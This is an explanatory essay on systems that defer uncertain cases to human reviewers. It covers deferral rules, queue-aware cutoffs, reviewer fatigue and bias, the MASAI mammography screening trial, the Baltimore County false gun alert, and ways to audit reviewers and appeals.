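Suppose that, among cases with a certain input, 60% are positive, 40% are negative, and the reviewer labels 90% correctly. Training pushes the outputs for "positive", "negative" and "defer" towards 0.6, 0.4 and 0.9, each divided by their sum, which gives 32%, 21% and 47%. "Defer" is highest, as it should be, because the reviewer is right 90% of the time and the classifier's best guess, "positive", would be right only 60% of the time.

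Mao, Mohri and Zhong (2025) extend the problem to several experts, each with a cost that may vary from case to case. They consider two approaches, either training the classifier and the deferral rule together, or keeping an existing classifier and training only the rule that chooses between it and the experts. A hospital that has already bought its software would normally have to use the second approach.

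Training a system to defer to several experts is expensive because the usual method needs every expert's answer to every training case. With five experts and 10,000 cases, that is 50,000 answers. *Budgeted Multiple-Expert Deferral* (DeSalvo, Mohri and colleagues, 2025) reduces the number by asking at most one expert about each case. Its method picks an expert at random and is more likely to ask when the deferral rules still under consideration disagree about that expert. In the paper's experiments, it matched the standard method's accuracy with fewer than 40% of the queries, and the reduction was larger when there were more experts.

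A system can also choose what information the reviewer sees. In the method of Montreuil and colleagues, it compares the expected loss of every combination of expert and extra information, including a penalty for using each. For example, suppose consulting a doctor adds 0.05 to the loss and ordering a lab test adds 0.04. If the doctor is wrong 25% of the time without the test and 10% with it, the expected loss is 0.30 without the test and 0.19 with it. A classifier with a 22% chance of error should therefore defer the case only if the doctor can order the test. The system has to decide before it sees the test result, so it can only go by how much such tests usually help.

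### Twenty-four reviewers

Suppose the clinic belongs to a network that handles 10,000 patients a day. Deferring 48% of them creates about 4,800 reviews a day, which requires 24 reviewers if each can do 200. If they take new readings, they prevent about 390 errors a day, or one for every 12 reviews. With the narrower range, 14 reviewers would prevent about 340. If the 24 reviewers only look at the old readings, hiring them doesn't reduce errors.

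Twenty-four people also have no spare capacity. If one of them is ill, 200 patients have to wait until the next day. If the software starts deferring 50% of cases instead of 48%, the backlog grows by 200 a day and reaches 1,000 by the end of a five-day week.

Saketos, Réveillard and colleagues (2026), in *To Defer or Not to Defer?*, propose a cutoff that changes with the length of the queue. They study a language model whose uncertain answers go to human experts. The cost of deferring a question includes the expert's time and the extra delay for questions that arrive later. With an error cost of 1, the system defers an answer when

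chance that the answer is right < 1 − cost of adding it to the queue.

If adding a case to an empty queue carries a penalty of 0.1, the system defers cases whose labels are less than 90% likely to be right. If a long queue raises the penalty to 0.3, it defers only those below 70%. In the worked example, that change would cut daily reviews from 4,800 to about 2,100 and let staff clear a backlog, but the error rate among the cases the software labels would rise from 2.5% to 8.2%. A clinic that adopts such a rule accepts more errors on busy days, and patients might want to know that.

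Saketos and colleagues tested their method on mathematics and medical questions with small Qwen models. Taking the queue of waiting questions into account made no difference when experts could answer each question before the next arrived, but it became essential when they couldn't keep up. They assumed experts are always right, so the study tests only how to manage the queue.

Deferring more cases as a precaution can fill the reviewers' queue with cases the classifier would have labelled correctly. Alsayed (2026), in *When AI Should Not Decide*, used language models to assess 216 synthetic job-interview answers and added a check that withheld a recommendation if rewording the answer might change it. The check deferred 11 more decisions, ten of which had matched the reference labels. Eleven cases is a small sample, and the reference labels were made with the help of AI, so they may be wrong.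 But some unnecessary review is normal, since the clinic's software would also have labelled most of its deferred patients correctly.

### Reviewers who tire

The deferral rule needs the reviewer's current chance of error, which can change within hours. Mou and colleagues cite a workshop study of 197 radiologists whose specificity on mammograms (breast X-rays) was 82.74% in the early morning and 71.70% in the late morning, so false alarms rose from about 17 to 28 per 100 healthy cases. Mou and colleagues also found that nine of the people who labelled the CIFAR-10H photographs had passed the attention checks even though their accuracy fell by more than ten percentage points between the first and second halves of their sessions.

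A tired reviewer can make the final result worse than no review. Suppose the noise in the doctor's reading doubles from 0.5 to 1, but the clinic still averages it equally with the software's reading. If the doctor reviews every patient, the error rate rises to 16.2%, compared with 14.8% for the software alone. The tired reading still contains useful information, so if the clinic knew about the change and gave the software's reading four times as much weight as the doctor's, the error rate would be 13.4%.

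Mou and colleagues built a system that learns how an expert's accuracy usually changes over a session and also tracks whether the expert got recent cases right. They tested it with simulated experts who followed the accuracy curves of three real CIFAR-10H labellers. Compared with a system that ignored time, it raised the combined accuracy of classifier and expert from 90.4% to 93.7% for the labeller whose accuracy dropped most sharply, and by 2.2 and 0.9 points for the other two. The gains were similar when they replayed the labellers' real answers, although the smallest could have been due to chance.

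They also found gains on chest X-rays and hate speech, but for the X-rays they exaggerated the experts' decline to make the methods easier to tell apart. How much a hospital would gain is therefore unknown.

Most of the benefit on the photographs came from knowing the usual pattern. Withholding all feedback about the expert's recent answers lowered performance by at most 0.36 points. Feedback mattered more when the expert had an unexpected bad spell. The system gets this feedback only on cases it defers, so if it stops deferring to a tired expert, it can't detect when that person has recovered. Mou and colleagues therefore suggest sending the expert a few cases anyway. They also warn that an employer could use records of this feedback to monitor individual workers.

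### Reviewers who differ, and reviewers who agree too easily

Some people are much better than others at the same task, even when everyone is rested. *The influence of face recognition ability and race* (Dobolyi, Greenspan and colleagues, 2026) compared human judgments of how similar faces look with those of six face-recognition systems. Nearly 4,000 people took a standard test of face recognition, according to CU Boulder Today's *Think a human reviewer can catch an AI mistake?* (2026). Their abilities varied widely, and those with high scores tended to agree more with the algorithms. Agreement also sometimes depended on whether the faces were Black or white, but not in the same way for every system.

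Police and companies often have a person check each match that such a system proposes. Dobolyi told CU Boulder Today that an average person may be no better than the software, and that reviewers' performance, like that of models, needs to be measured. That seems right, but the study measured agreement about similarity, not how often reviewers catch a false match. The people who score best may even share some of the software's mistakes. When software searches millions of photographs, it returns the faces it rates most similar, and a reviewer who judges faces in much the same way may find a wrong match convincing.

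Shared mistakes reduce the value of a second opinion. If the noise in the doctor's reading has a correlation of 0.5 with the noise in the software's, measuring every patient twice lowers the error rate to 13.0%, compared with 10.8% if the noise is uncorrelated. If the correlation is 1, the second measurement doesn't lower the error rate at all.

Reviewers can also repeat the software's mistakes by trusting its output. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026) reviews studies of doctors who use AI. In experiments with medical images, their accuracy fell sharply when the AI made a wrong suggestion or missed a cancer. Wrong advice from a language model misled even physicians who had taken a course in AI literacy. In one colonoscopy study, doctors who had got used to AI support found precancerous growths in 22.4% of the examinations they did without it, down from 28.4% before AI was introduced.

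Sánchez classes these findings as signals because each rests on a single study or on a design that doesn't rule out other explanations. The colonoscopy study, for instance, compared doctors before and after, and other things may have changed in between. Sánchez also worked alone in choosing the studies and didn't try to find every relevant one.

Doctors can also trust a machine too little. In a randomised trial that Sánchez describes, physicians with access to GPT-4 scored 76% on written diagnostic cases and those without it 74%, a difference that could be due to chance. The model alone scored 92%. Telling reviewers to be sceptical is therefore not enough, because they need to know when the software is likely to be wrong.

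In the worked example, a doctor who takes a second reading is wrong about 20% of the withheld patients, and the software would be wrong about 28%. If the doctor sees the software's preferred label and adopts it in a random half of these cases regardless of the new reading, the error rate rises to 24%, which removes half the benefit of the review. As a simple precaution, reviewers can record their own answer before they see the software's. They can change it afterwards, and the record shows how often they did and whether that helped.

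### How many radiologists should read a scan

The best evidence on dividing work between software and people comes from breast cancer screening. In European programmes, two radiologists normally read each mammogram. The Swedish MASAI trial tested whether software could identify which scans need two readers. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernstrom and Josefsson, 2026) reports the final results for 105,934 women randomly assigned to the new procedure or to ordinary double reading between April 2021 and December 2022.

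The software gave each scan a risk score from 1 to 10 and highlighted suspicious areas for the radiologists. According to *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading*, one radiologist read the scans with scores of 1 to 9, and two read those with a score of 10. *Over-detection and over-surveillance in breast screening* reports that about 90% of scans had a single reader. That explains the 44% reduction in work that the trial measured, because 100 scans need about 110 readings instead of 200, which is 45% fewer.

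This differs from deferral as described so far because a radiologist reads every scan, and the software determines only whether a second radiologist reads it too. The second reader also gets the scans with the highest scores, rather than those with a probability near 50%. When very few women have cancer and missing a cancer is much worse than a false alarm, the difficult decisions are among the highest scores.

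| Outcome | With AI | Double reading |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers found at screening, per 1,000 women | 6.4 | 5.0 |
| Interval cancers, per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Sensitivity | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity | 98.5% | 98.5% |

An interval cancer is one that screening didn't find and that doctors diagnosed before the next screening or within two years. The rate of these cancers was the trial's main outcome, because finding more cancers at screening would be no improvement if the procedure didn't find the dangerous ones. Gommers and colleagues decided in advance that AI-supported reading would pass if they could rule out an increase of more than 20% in this rate. The rate was 12% lower with AI, with a 95% confidence interval from 35% lower to 18% higher, so it passed.

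ecancer's *AI-supported mammography screening results in fewer aggressive and advanced breast cancers* (2026) reports the 12% as a reduction that AI brings about. The trial doesn't establish that. There were 82 interval cancers in one group and 93 in the other, and a difference of 11 could easily be due to chance. What the trial does show is that radiologists can do 44% less reading without a large increase in missed cancers, which is already an important result.

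The higher sensitivity also needs careful interpretation. Sensitivity here is the number of cancers found at screening divided by that number plus the interval cancers. Screening with AI found 76 more cancers than ordinary screening (338 versus 262) but was followed by only 11 fewer interval cancers. Some of the other 65 may be cancers that the next round of screening would have found, and earlier treatment may help those women. Others may be cancers that would never have caused harm, and finding those raises sensitivity but subjects women to treatment they don't need. Sánchez points out that none of the trial's three published analyses measured such overdiagnosis or deaths from breast cancer.

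The trial took place in one country, with one AI system, one type of mammography device and fairly experienced radiologists. It also introduced the highlighted areas and the choice of how many readers each scan got together, so nobody can tell how much each contributed to the result. The highlighting may account for more of the extra cancers found, since most scans had fewer readers than before.

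The software version also affects how many cancers get a second reader. *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading* applied two versions, one of them used in MASAI, to the same past scans. The older version gave the top score to 87.1% of the cancers that screening had found, and the newer one to 93.5%. Under MASAI's rule, about one in eight of these cancers would have had a single reader with the older version, and about one in fifteen with the newer one. Both versions gave the top score to only about 45% of the interval cancers, so most of those would have had one reader instead of two.

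Other trials divided the work differently. *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening* describes the Swedish trial ScreenTrustCAD, in which software and two radiologists read each scan independently, and the radiologists didn't see the software's result. A scan that the software scored high enough went to a joint discussion even if neither radiologist had picked it out. This keeps the radiologists from deferring to the software in their first reading, but both still have to read every scan. The trial also found that replacing one of the two radiologists with software didn't reduce the number of cancers detected. *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography* advises against averaging the results of such trials, because they were designed to answer different questions.

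### A cancelled alert in Baltimore County

A reviewer can make the right decision without changing the outcome. On 20 October 2025, student Taki Allen was outside Kenwood High School in Baltimore County, Maryland, after football practice. He had finished a packet of crisps and put the packet in his pocket, according to The Baltimore Banner. A few minutes later, police officers pointed their guns at him, ordered him to the ground, handcuffed him and searched him. They found the crisp packet.

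The school system uses software from Omnilert that checks footage from more than 7,000 cameras for objects that look like guns. The schools and the police later published a joint timeline, which appears in East County Times' *BCPS Omnilert Mistakens Kenwood Student’s Bag of Chips for Gun*.

| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 7:04 p.m. | The software issues an alert |
| 7:05–7:06 | Two school safety officials and a police department official review the alert and cancel it |
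| 7:17 | The school's principal reports the alert to the officer assigned to the school, who calls the local police station |
| 7:23 | The first officer arrives, responding to a report of a suspicious person with a weapon |

The reviewers corrected the software's mistake within about two minutes, and the police arrived 17 minutes after that. Under the official procedure, a cancelled alert leads to no further action. But other administrators also receive the alerts, together with any cancellations, "for awareness purposes". This gave the false alarm a second route to the police that bypassed the reviewers. The timeline doesn't show whether the principal had seen the cancellation.

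Maria Lungu and Steven Johnson, two researchers writing in Salon, use the case to argue that people treat the probabilities AI systems produce as certainties. They compare it to the case of Angela Lipps, a grandmother from Tennessee who spent five months in jail after face-recognition software linked her to fraud in North Dakota, a state she had never visited. Their point fits the last step in Baltimore County, where a possible gun detected by the software had become "a suspicious person with a weapon". But that description also left out that three people had looked at the image and decided that no response was needed.

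A more accurate detector would have made this incident less likely. So would a higher threshold, though it would also miss more guns. But the failure after 7:06 had nothing to do with the classifier. The obvious fix is to alert administrators only after a reviewer has confirmed the detection, or to make sure a cancellation reaches everyone who received the alert and the police ask about it before they leave. Instead, the schools and the police promised reminders in the annual safety training, told administrators to take any concerns directly to senior officials, and said they would remind officers of the after-hours procedure. These measures rely on people remembering the rule in an emergency. Government Technology reports that Superintendent Myriam Rogers defended the use of the software.

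### Checking the reviewers

A clinic can measure its reviewers' accuracy by mixing cases with known answers into their ordinary work. The reviewers shouldn't be able to recognize these cases, or they may take extra care with them. With 100 such cases, the clinic can measure an error rate of 20% to within about 8 percentage points either way, and with 400 it can measure it to within about 4. A reviewer who gets five a day finishes 100 in four working weeks and spends only 2.5% of working time on them. Spreading the cases over the day would also show whether the reviewer's accuracy drops before lunch.

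A clinic can check a reviewer's decision against the later diagnosis if the patient's disease became obvious, but many borderline cases never get a known answer. For those, the clinic can give the same case to two reviewers, or to the same reviewer a month later, without showing the earlier decision. If the two decisions differ, the outcome depends on who reviewed the case or when, though agreement doesn't prove the decision right.

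Reviewers see only what the classifier sends them, so the clinic also needs to audit the cases that the software labelled alone. Saketos and colleagues stress that an unreviewed answer gives no information about whether it was right. Suppose a language model is right 60% of the time at a certain level of confidence, but the first five answers that experts check are all right, which has an 8% chance of happening. A system that relies on those five results will stop sending such answers to experts, so it will never get the evidence to correct its estimate. Their method avoids this by assuming the lowest accuracy that is plausible given the evidence so far, so the system keeps sending answers to experts until it has enough evidence to stop.

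In the network with 10,000 patients a day, the software labels about 5,200 alone and gets about 130 of them wrong. An audit of 100 random cases a day, which is half of one reviewer's work, would normally find about 13 errors in a five-day week. With the replacement instrument that reads 0.5 too high, it would find about 37, so the clinic would notice the problem within a week. The auditors need better information than the software had, such as a more precise test, or they will repeat its errors.

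Appeals reveal other mistakes, because the person appealing often knows something that isn't in the input. For example, a student can show the drafts of an essay that a detector has flagged. But appeals come almost entirely from people the label has hurt. A patient whom the software wrongly labels healthy has no reason to complain, and someone who gets an answer to a dangerous request won't report it.

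The share of appeals that succeed is a poor measure of the error rate. Suppose 100 of 1,000 labels are wrong, and half of the people with a wrong label appeal, along with 5% of those with a correct one. That makes 95 appeals, of which 50 (53%) should succeed, although only 10% of the labels were wrong. If people had to pay to appeal or wait a year for the result, fewer would appeal, and the number of successful appeals would fall without any improvement in the labels. Someone other than the first reviewer should hear the appeal and be able to consider new evidence.

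Finally, reviewers' decisions can improve the category definitions, provided the institution records why each reviewer disagreed with the classifier. If the reviewer had a second reading, the problem was the input, and the definition can stay as it is. If the definition was unclear, as the Mount Fuji labelling rules were about a mountain that is 60% covered, the institution should add the reviewer's answer to the written rules, and the developer can relabel similar cases in the training data. The institution should also date each change, so that nobody mistakes the effect of a new rule for a decline in the classifier's accuracy.

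Training the classifier on reviewers' decisions is risky. The cases sent to reviewers are not a random sample, so they can skew its estimates of how common each class is. If reviewers saw the classifier's suggestion before they decided, some of the new labels are its own errors that reviewers accepted, and training on them reinforces those errors.
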